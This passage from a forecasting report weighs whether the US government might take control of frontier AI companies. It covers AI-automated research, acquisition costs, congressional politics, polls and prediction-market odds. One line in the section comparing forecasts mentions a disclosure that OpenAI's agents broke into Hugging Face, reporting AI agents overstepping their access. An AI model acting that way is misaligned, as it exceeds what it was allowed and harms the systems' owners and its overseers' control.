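American arrangements in 2026 had a similar weakness. Anthropic promised the government access to new models before their release, but that access could still come months after its own researchers began using them. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems offered to third parties. If officials first saw a model six months after a company began using it, task length would nearly triple during the delay, assuming it doubled every four months. The government could demand information sooner under the Defense Production Act, but officials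 would have to know what to ask for.

Companies have a reason to tell the government more than the law requires. The fictional company OpenBrain briefs officials because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it and might discover the model anyway. The June order to Anthropic gives real companies a similar reason. But officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, so companies could also conclude from the order that showing officials a powerful model makes restrictions more likely.

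### AI that speeds up AI research

Officials' warning time would shrink fastest if AI did most of the research that improves AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

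How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. Experiments also need computing power, which extra AI researchers do not supply. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, where AI has taken over all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as before.

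Some independent evidence also indicates that AI still struggles with research judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot show how quickly this will change, but they suggest that officials should watch how often experts accept AI-produced research, as well as how much of a company's code AI writes.

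The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason for forecasters to give more weight to very short warning times. It is weaker evidence of an early takeover, because the reports came from the companies, and officials responded to the year's other alarms with measures well short of a takeover.

### Fast and gradual progress

If progress is fast, the government will mostly have to use powers it already has. It can issue export-control letters, introduce new contract terms and place security staff inside a company within days or weeks. It could order data centres to be reserved for one project within months. Anything that needs a new statute, a large appropriation or a new agency is likely to come too late, unless Congress prepares it in advance or acts as quickly as it did on airport security in 2001. A president might also seize a company without clear authority and let the courts respond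 afterwards.

With gradual progress, the government has time to try audits, licences and partial controls, and to see whether they work, before it considers a takeover. Companies also have time to challenge each measure in court. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a research collective breaks through the safeguards on a freely available model by December 2027, and hackers then use the uncensored versions that circulate online. By mid-2028, after a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the EU and China have banned publishing large models' weights. The crisis in this scenario leads to general regulation rather than direct intervention.

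More time can also weaken the government's position. In another of the think tank's endings, a few companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. A company that grows for ten years before officials confront it may be richer, more useful to the military and harder to replace than it would have been after two.

A takeover under a new law may be most likely if AI progresses at a moderate pace, fast enough to alarm officials but slow enough for them to act. Suppose that with very fast progress, there is a 90% chance that officials want control but only a 10% chance that they can pass a law in time. The chance of both is 9%. With moderate progress and a 50% chance of each, it is 25%. With slow progress, a 15% chance that they want control and a 90% chance that they can pass the law, it is 13.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how faster progress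 could sometimes lower the odds of a takeover.

Progress might also stall, which would weaken the national security case for control and strengthen the financial one. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, defence analysts stop expecting AI to provide a decisive military advantage. In one ending, AI stocks then fall sharply and several start-ups cannot raise money, though the largest companies survive. If a heavily indebted frontier AI company failed in such a crash, the government might rescue it and acquire a large stake.

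## What holds the government back, and who wants it to act

A financial crash would make a frontier AI company much cheaper to take over, but in early December 2026 the leading companies were still very expensive. OpenAI's November funding valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. At that valuation, a majority stake would cost about $625 billion. That is about sixty times the roughly $10 billion total for all the government's company stakes in the February count, and more than twenty times the $26.7 billion total in Fortune's later count.

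A government that bought OpenAI would also take on its financial commitments and losses. The company has said it is committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents, according to a report in The Information that Lichtenberg cites. The government would have to pay for the infrastructure, renegotiate the contracts or accept a smaller company.

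Congress could fund the purchase in an emergency. It would cost about 2% of GDP, and in 2020 Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Without an emergency, few members would want to explain to voters why the money was going to OpenAI's shareholders.

### Building a project instead of buying a company

The government could also spend the money on a project of its own. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large such a project could be. It was written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

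Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 computing operations. Berg and Ho also estimated what the government could do by pooling most of the country's AI chips. By the end of 2027, it would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but Berg and Ho think the government could supply the power by giving the project priority under the Defense Production Act.

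Berg and Ho assume that the project has ample money and political support, and they do not predict that it will happen. Their date can also no longer be met, because the three years of spending should have started in 2025. The government could still pool existing chips, which they calculate would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest private effort, worth about a year of progress. But those chips belong to companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the government would have to compel or pay the owners. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might give the government its best reason to start a project while cutting off the supply of new chips.

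### Staff, data centres and foreign investors

Researchers can resign when the government takes over their employer. Compensation for their shares would make this easier for many of them by giving them cash. Most civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers make. The government could pay more by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it does at Los Alamos, where salaries do not have to follow the civil service scale.

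Security clearances are a harder problem. They normally require American citizenship and can take months, and frontier AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Officials could make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did for refugees such as Enrico Fermi. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and his case would make officials worried about Chinese spies reluctant to grant exceptions.

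A takeover of OpenAI would not include most of the computers it uses. Amazon, for example, hosts OpenAI's models under a cloud agreement. Amazon also promised OpenAI $50 billion in March 2026, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to The Straits Times. If the government took over OpenAI before either happened, it might have to replace the $35 billion.

Foreign governments and companies also have large stakes in American AI companies. SoftBank, a Japanese firm, agreed in March to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. Humain, a Saudi AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The United Arab Emirates might pair its investment in OpenAI with computing capacity on its own territory, according to a CNBC report cited in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in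 talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). No American statute would let a president requisition a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates could withdraw the capacity if the US government seized OpenAI.

### What the government gets without a takeover

Officials already get much of what they want from AI companies through contracts and promises. Eight companies have agreed to deploy their systems on classified networks, and Anthropic has promised access to new models before release. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Lichtenberg. A takeover would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and, as long as the companies cooperate, add little to what officials can see or use.

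These arrangements do not let officials stop a company from training a model or force it to supply one on terms it rejects, so they would be a poor substitute for control if the government urgently needed to do either.

### Trump and the Republicans

Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. But in June he wanted to meet the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich". Techdirt, which quotes these remarks, suspects he was demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

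The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to slowing the companies down but not to the government owning part of them, since a shareholder gains when a company grows faster. If so, he would accept a deal for shares much more readily than a law that let officials block new models. The June order on Fable 5 fits this explanation less well, because his administration used it to take a leading model off the market.

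Republicans disagree among themselves. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacks AI companies on his *War Room* show over copyright, job losses and the power of unelected technologists. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until 2026, argues that a government with its own AI would use it for censorship and surveillance. In a post quoted in LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'* (2026), he wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should be even more worried about "Central Government AI".

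### Arguments for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders justifies his 50% stock tax partly by arguing that the public deserves a share of AI companies' proceeds. The companies trained their models on the public's books, art and code "without acknowledgment, without compensation", he wrote in an article quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). He would pay dividends first and later fund health care, education and housing. He also says billionaires should not decide the future of AI. Only this second argument supports the votes and board seats in his bill, because a passive fund could give the public a share of the profits without them.

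Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to go further and expropriate the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so it would not allow that while the companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each.

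A third proposal depends on the companies failing. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. They want Congress to turn the labs' research into national laboratories if investors conclude that the labs will never be profitable. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Staff would earn civil service wages, and anyone who objected could leave. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, which the pair wrote two months earlier, shares the senator's worry about concentrated power but rejects his plan to take half the stock.

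One weakness in Schneier and Sanders's argument is that if free models are nearly as good, the government could run those on public computers instead of buying OpenAI. They answer that the labs' scientists are unusually talented, but those scientists are the people most likely to leave over a pay cut. The condition their argument depends on has not arisen either, since investors were still putting money into OpenAI in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

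The left is divided over nationalizing AI. The socialist magazine Jacobin ran three conflicting articles on it in July 2026. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* supports going beyond the half stake proposed by Senator Sanders. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* objects that employers use AI to make labour cheaper and would still do so under public ownership. According to *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI company unless workers and citizens had a real say in it.

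Security hawks worry instead about Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and cites this as a reason for deeper government involvement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely American project.

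### What the executives have said

According to Futurism, Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". His later offer of 5% of OpenAI may have been partly defensive, since a company that has already given the public a share is better placed to argue against a law that would take half.

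Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has given the bluntest warnings. He said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, and that he had been telling other executives so for six months. He argues that companies invite a takeover when they boast that AI will eliminate office jobs while refusing to work with the military. Elon Musk called an earlier version of this argument a "good point".

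By September Karp had a different explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about government intervention. He argued that they wanted to shed legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and secure their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Karp knows both the labs and the Pentagon well, but he has an interest in the outcome, because Palantir sells software to the military and benefits when AI companies cooperate with it. He has not published a probability or date that anyone could check.

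### The case against state control

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to government ownership, whether outright or through small stakes, because officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, instead of letting competition between companies show which ideas work. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

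Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, adds that a government that owned shares in AI companies would stop being a neutral regulator and become an investor seeking profit, which would probably lead to corruption. Realtid's *Miljardären Bloomberg varnar för Trumps AI-planer* reports that he wants Congress to reform the tax code if AI companies contribute too little. Kalash, who supports small stakes, shares the concern about government ownership, warning that the government might shield its companies from antitrust cases and safety rules.

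Thierer has the better argument about innovation, but supporters of public ownership have two good replies. First, Schneier and Sanders point to public laboratories' successes in spaceflight and nuclear power, and argue that rival labs waste resources by training similar models. But the public laboratories mostly created new fields instead of absorbing companies with hundreds of millions of users. Second, Belfield's cost estimates suggest that Thierer's competitive market is already very small, because almost no company can afford a frontier training run. Even so, a few competitors produce more approaches than one would. The innovation argument would carry less weight with officials who wanted to slow AI down.

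### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that they flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 and, by an Associated Press estimate, won about 255 House seats. They take control in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

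These majorities are too small for Democrats to pass AI laws over Trump's opposition. With 54 senators, they need six Republicans to end a filibuster. They would need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives to override a veto. They could attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that Trump would find hard to reject, but he could still bargain over the terms.

They can investigate without his consent. Committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, leading House Democrats asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). A subpoena would make such a request legally binding, but it would give investigators only information,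 not control over the companies.

Democrats mainly propose general regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release, and Representative Lori Trahan wants developers to be liable for harm their systems cause. Others favour a federal charter for AI companies like the one banks hold. The charter matters more to forecasters than the other proposals because bank regulators can remove executives and put a failing bank into receivership. A law that copied these powers would give the government a way to intervene directly in a single AI company.

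Trump would probably veto mandatory audits, but given his interest in shares, he might sign a bill that gave the public part of OpenAI. Senator Sanders and some newly elected democratic socialists might vote for it. Moderate Democrats from states Trump carried, such as James Talarico of Texas, would be harder to persuade, and so would Republicans who agree with Sacks.

### Public opinion

Polls show much clearer support for regulating AI than for owning it. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,002 registered voters surveyed in May 2026 said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked to choose, 80% of voters, and 77% of Republicans, put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech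 industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%), which does not suggest much appetite for a takeover. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast.

One survey did ask about ownership, and 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That is high support for a proposal so far from existing law. However, people who want a share of the profits may not want officials to run the companies, and support often falls once opponents campaign against a proposal. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) reports significant support for nationalizing AI in another poll, but only among Democratic voters. The public would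 probably let a president take shares in AI companies, but these polls give little guidance on whether voters would accept a seizure.

### Which obstacles would survive a crisis

A crash and a security emergency would weaken different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Financial crash | Security emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls sharply | Stays high, but Congress is more willing to pay |
| Staff | More stay, because rivals are hiring less | Some stay out of duty, but clearance rules exclude others |
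| Private data centres | Owners need customers and may welcome the government | Officials can requisition those in the United States |
| Foreign investors | Have less left to lose | Officials worry less about offending them |
| Existing contracts | A failing company may not be able to fulfil them | Still enough unless a company refuses or cannot keep its models secure |
| Political resistance | Strong, because voters dislike bailouts | Weak at first |

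If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, a majority stake would cost about $63 billion. The president and Congress would still have to agree that the public should own it, and many of them would prefer to let Microsoft or Amazon buy it. In a security emergency, the price would matter less, because the government could take control first and let the courts settle compensation later. Political resistance would probably fall faster than any other obstacle, since members of Congress who had opposed a takeover would not want voters to blame them for the next attack.

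Staffing would remain difficult in both cases, and more so in a security emergency, when officials would trust foreign researchers least. This makes a takeover less likely to succeed but may not do much to prevent one. The government took over AT&T in 1918 even though it had to rely on the company's own managers. Those managers had few other places to work, but AI researchers who disliked the new owner could move to another country or to a rival company, unless the government took over the rivals too.

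## Published forecasts and what they measure

Several groups have weighed these pressures and obstacles and estimated probabilities. Their estimates range from 3% to 79%, but they mostly concern different events with different deadlines.

### The IAPS workshop

The most careful estimate comes from a three-hour online workshop that the think tank IAPS ran in 2025. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney describe it in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places including the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public sector divisions of two major AI companies.

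The workshop concerned the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms and inventing new model designs. The definition excludes engineering large training runs and designing chips. In principle, one could test a candidate system by giving some teams ten weeks with no AI newer than 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced them. In practice, a panel of experts would probably have to decide whether a system qualifies.

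Participants had to assume that AIR-10 first arrives in the United States by the end of 2035, then estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. As in IAPS's review of past innovations, a project would count only if the government both controlled the timing of development and received the finished product. This excludes a case where the president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, and a law that made companies hand over finished models but gave the government no say in their training.

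The workshop used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method for questioning experts in rounds. IDEA lets participants learn from each other but does not require them to agree. It went as follows:

1. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, trained the participants to express uncertainty as a range.
2. The organizers clarified the definitions, which participants had already read.
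3. Each participant privately entered a forecast and the reasons for it.
4. The organizers revealed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
5. The organizers showed data on past technologies and a tool for weighting them.
6. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of the disagreements.
7. Participants made their final forecasts, and the organizers averaged them.

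The data in step 5 were IAPS's figures on how often the government had led five kinds of past American innovation. If a participant gave all five kinds equal weight, the tool produced a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but most changes were small, and first forecasts closely predicted final ones.

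Participants' final estimates averaged 34%, far below the tool's figure. They evidently thought the government was less likely to lead AI than its record with earlier technologies suggests. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. This gap is weak evidence that the two groups see the question differently, because there were only five experts and a single one answering 60 points lower would have closed it.

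Each participant also gave a 90% interval, the range they were 90% confident would contain the probability given by an ideal forecaster with all available information. These intervals averaged 11% to 61%. A typical participant therefore thought better information could make a government-led project look either quite unlikely or more likely than not.

### Participants' reasons

Four participants expected the government to support private companies instead of leading a project itself, because of its belief in markets or its lack of in-house expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before the government, which moves slowly, had a project ready. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and they had seen its strategic importance. One suspected that AIR-10 would not catch officials' attention. Three participants thought a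 government-led project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching American AI, and one cited the government's long involvement in risky technologies as a reason to expect such a project.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* divides the 34% into five scenarios:

- **A consortium of two or more labs (14%).** Four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner. A consortium might also need coordination more than public money. However, rival companies might work together badly.
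- **A single private contractor (9%).** The companies already want to build such a system, and a contract would bring them funding and perhaps legal protection. Some might also sign because they feared harsher measures later.
- **A government laboratory (4%).** Four participants objected that government labs are far behind the companies in computing power and talent.
- **A nationalized company (4%).** A sudden disaster might prompt a takeover, but participants expected opposition from the public and lobbyists, and resignations by staff.
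- **A company under legal compulsion (3%).** Five participants thought this would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Two thought it unnecessary, since companies are already trying to build AIR-10.

Takeover and compulsion together account for 7 percentage points of the 34% total, or about a fifth. Most of the remaining 27 points come from scenarios in which private labs would work with the government under contract or in a consortium.

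The 7% for the nationalization scenario covers only cases in which the government takes over a single lab midway through building AIR-10. A takeover before the project began would count as a government laboratory, and a government merger of several companies would count as a consortium. The 34% excludes any takeover after the model was finished, although two participants thought the government was more likely to nationalize a company at that stage. The participants' answers are therefore compatible with a chance of takeover by 2035 well above 4%.

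The compulsion scenario is also narrow, because the workshop's rules would treat a company that officials pressured into signing a contract as a voluntary contractor. Three participants argued that the political climate did not support compulsion and was unlikely to change. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 weakens that argument, though the Pentagon was demanding an existing model rather than the construction of a new one.

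All these figures assume that AIR-10 arrives first in the United States by 2035. A forecaster who gives that a 60% chance would put the overall chance of a government-led project building it by then at about 20%, and the chance of the takeover and compulsion scenarios at about 4%.

Participants also estimated a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built AIR-10, the military or an intelligence agency would control it. This implies about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project would build AIR-10, under the same assumption about AIR-10. The corresponding share in the historical data was 77%, but the organizers had not calculated it before the workshop. Some participants preferred the Energy Department for the role because it has more high-performance computing and military control might exclude foreign researchers.

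### Metaculus and Manifold

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people submit probabilities without betting. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is a Metaculus question that also covers AI projects and has a deadline of the end of 2028. In November 2025, 82 forecasters put the probability at 20%. By June 2026, 111 forecasters put it at 23%, according to a list of related questions in Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*. The group's larger size makes this one of the more useful public forecasts. The probability rose only slightly over a period in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

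Two other Metaculus questions concern narrower events. In June 2025, 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12% chance that the group would belong to a nationalized organization. The second question has no deadline, so the organization could be nationalized long after 2035.

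Manifold users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* resolves yes if the government gains dominant managerial authority over the company or its main models before 2030. A board made up mostly of federal officials would count, as would a forced shutdown, an agency copying OpenAI's technology without permission, or credible reports that officials consistently directed the chief executive's major decisions. Ordinary contracts would not count. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June 2026, but one such decision is not enough to show consistent direction.

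The price in that market fell from 37% in November 2024, with 67 traders, to 30% in April 2025 and 21% in February 2026, with 88 traders. Part of the fall reflects the shorter time left. If traders had kept the yearly probability implied by the 37%, the price would have been about 30% by February 2026. The rest means that traders had come to think government control less likely in any given year.

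Traders on Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave much higher probabilities. In September 2025 they gave a 47% chance to hard nationalization of at least one frontier AI company by 1 January 2030, and 78% to soft nationalization, though only nine people had traded. Hard nationalization requires either majority ownership with voting rights or comprehensive control. Comprehensive control would normally mean most of four things: the staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the products.

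A takeover of a fairly small developer could make the whole question resolve yes, so the 47% is not the chance that the government takes over OpenAI or Google. Traders gave OpenAI 21%, Google DeepMind 19%, Anthropic 25% and xAI 30%. They gave 39% to "other" frontier companies, a category that covers developers of models with more than a trillion parameters, trained using more than 10^24 operations and more than $10 million of computing. The operations threshold is a hundredth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

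Manifold's small markets are also hard to reconcile with one another. In the same month, nine traders put the chance of *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which requires federal ownership or control of a major lab, at only 23%. If the two markets described the same event, the chance of it happening in 2029, given that it hadn't happened earlier, would have to be about 31%. In February 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of a top US lab being nationalized by 2030 at 42% and the chance of the US or UK nationalizing a frontier lab by 2035 at 45%, although the second question allows five more years and another country.

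By June 2026, CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* showed a price of 79% for soft nationalization, with 12 participants. Two people had also answered the same question on Metaculus, where *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) shows 75% for soft and 40% for hard nationalization. The Metaculus forecasts are hardly independent support for Manifold's figures.

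The Manifold market *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* stood at 14% in April 2026, with four traders. Its rules count any power to override the company's leaders on model deployment, but exclude ordinary legal enforcement. The June export order overrode Anthropic's leaders on deployment, but reasonable judges could disagree about whether it was ordinary legal enforcement.

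### The real-money markets

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. One Kalshi contract pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. Its price was 37 cents on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40 cents in June, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets.

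People had traded only 419 of these contracts, which could pay out at most $419 in total. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. Real money usually gives traders a reason to correct bad prices, but nobody could have earned much by correcting this one.

Other contracts concern a federal stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026. Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027* reports that Kalshi's price implied a 20% chance in March. Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's price implied 13% on 18 May. In early June, President Trump welcomed the idea of public stakes, while Senator Sanders proposed taking half the companies' stock. The odds rose from 18% to 64% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*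 (2026). Prediction Hunt does not name the exchange, but the question has the same title as Kalshi's.

The jump was probably an overreaction to talk. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in* shows that Polymarket's price implied only a 16% chance of a US stake in OpenAI on 14 July, twelve days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. Manifold's OpenAI market reacted similarly in June 2024, rising 15 points after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his prediction of a government AGI project.

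Polymarket's contract on a US government stake in OpenAI counts a stake of any size, including convertible rights and shares held through a sovereign wealth fund. A binding agreement announced by the deadline is enough. The contract could therefore pay out on a passive 5% holding that gave the government no say in how OpenAI is run, so even a price of 64% would be weak evidence that a takeover was likely.

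### The forecasts side by side

The table gives the latest figure found for each event, plus the June peak for a stake in OpenAI. The newest figure is from 14 July 2026, so none reflects the midterm elections, the White House accord or the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Event | Condition | Deadline | Probability | Who estimated it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
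| Government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | AIR-10 arrives first in the US by 2035 | End of 2035 | 34% | IAPS workshop, 11 people, 2025 |
| The same, by nationalizing a company midway | Same | End of 2035 | 4% | Same |
| The same, by legal compulsion | Same | End of 2035 | 3% | Same |
| Nationalized organization develops the first AGI | Someone develops AGI | None | 12% | Metaculus, 69 forecasters, December 2024 |
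| US control of any US AI company or project | None | End of 2028 | 23% | Metaculus, 111 forecasters, June 2026 |
| Formal US veto over frontier AI deployment | None | End of 2027 | 10% | Metaculus, 18 forecasters, June 2025 |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier AI company | None | 1 January 2030 | 79% | Manifold, 12 people, June 2026, via CoinRithm |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier AI company | None | 1 January 2030 | 47% | Manifold, 9 traders, September 2025 |
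| US ownership or control of a major AI lab | None | End of 2028 | 23% | Manifold, 9 traders, September 2025 |
| US control of OpenAI or its major technologies | None | End of 2029 | 21% | Manifold, 88 traders, February 2026 |
| US functional control of Anthropic | None | End of 2027 | 14% | Manifold, 4 traders, April 2026 |
| US operational control of any private AI company or project | None | End of 2029 | 40% | Kalshi, 419 contracts, June 2026, via Octagon AI |
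| Federal stake in OpenAI | None | End of 2026 | 64% | Probably Kalshi, June 2026, via Prediction Hunt |
| Federal stake in OpenAI | None | End of 2026 | 16% | Polymarket, about $1,000 traded, July 2026, via Accrue |

The workshop's 34% and Manifold's 47% could both be reasonable, because either event can happen without the other. If the government bought a bankrupt AI developer in 2028, Manifold's question would resolve yes even if a private company later built AIR-10 alone. If private labs built AIR-10 together under government direction, the workshop's event would have happened, but the arrangement might never meet Manifold's test for hard nationalization.

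### Manifold's soft criteria in December 2026

Manifold requires federal control in at least two of three categories for soft nationalization: management (A), operations (B) and finance (C). Meeting one condition satisfies a category. The table compares each condition with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Category | Condition | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority | No known case |
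| A | Two or more voting board seats for government appointees | No known case |
| A | Federal approval of executives | No known case |
| B | Federal licence for large training runs | No |
| B | Approval of every customer contract above $10 million a year | No |
| B | Approval of every foreign customer | Arguably, for two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June |
| B | Approval of every government or military deployment | Arguably, through ordinary procurement rules |
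| B | Federal permits for large amounts of computing power | No |
| B | Security clearances for researchers on specified AI capabilities | Only for access to classified work |
| B | Federal cybersecurity rules stricter than industry's | Only as a condition of government work |
| B | Compulsory sharing of research before release | Doubtful: Anthropic promised access to models |
| C | Special government shares with a veto | No |
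| C | Government ownership of over 25% of votes | No |
| C | Profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing | No |

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best case for category B, because Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve those models to any foreign customer. But the company could still sell its older models abroad, and the department soon lifted the restriction. Manifold's criteria do not specify how long a condition must last.

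The condition on government deployments is even easier to satisfy. The requirement that federal agencies authorize outside cloud software before using it long predates this market, which opened in December 2024. Read literally, category B was therefore satisfied from the first day, which the question's author almost certainly did not intend.

Anthropic's promise to let officials test new models is harder to classify. It was voluntary only formally, because the company made it while an export order was keeping its best products off the market. But testing a model doesn't give officials the research behind it.

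Nvidia comes closest to meeting Category A, because officials helped bring back its chief executive. But they did so informally and had no standing right to approve his successor. Liaisons could also be working at a frontier company without any public announcement. Category C is clearer, since the federal government has no known holding in a frontier AI company. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would not meet it either, unless the shares carried a veto or a compulsory share of profits.

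The soft nationalization question should therefore not have resolved yes by early December, even on a generous reading of category B. The wording is also flawed, because the soft criteria name only OpenAI although the market covers other companies. Read literally, the criteria would exclude the June order to Anthropic, but traders presumably apply them to whichever company they are betting on.

On the generous reading, one more measure could be enough for the market to resolve yes. A golden share in OpenAI, like the one the US government holds in US Steel, would satisfy category C even if OpenAI kept its private owners, its managers and control of its research.

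## Why a confident prediction is hard, and how to build a careful one

Forecasters who agree on what counts as a takeover can still give very different probabilities. The US government has never taken over a frontier AI company, so they have no direct precedent. They can work from the record of government takeovers of other companies, or guess at the steps that would lead to a takeover and combine the chances of each. With either method, a modest change in the assumptions can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

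### What an empty record implies

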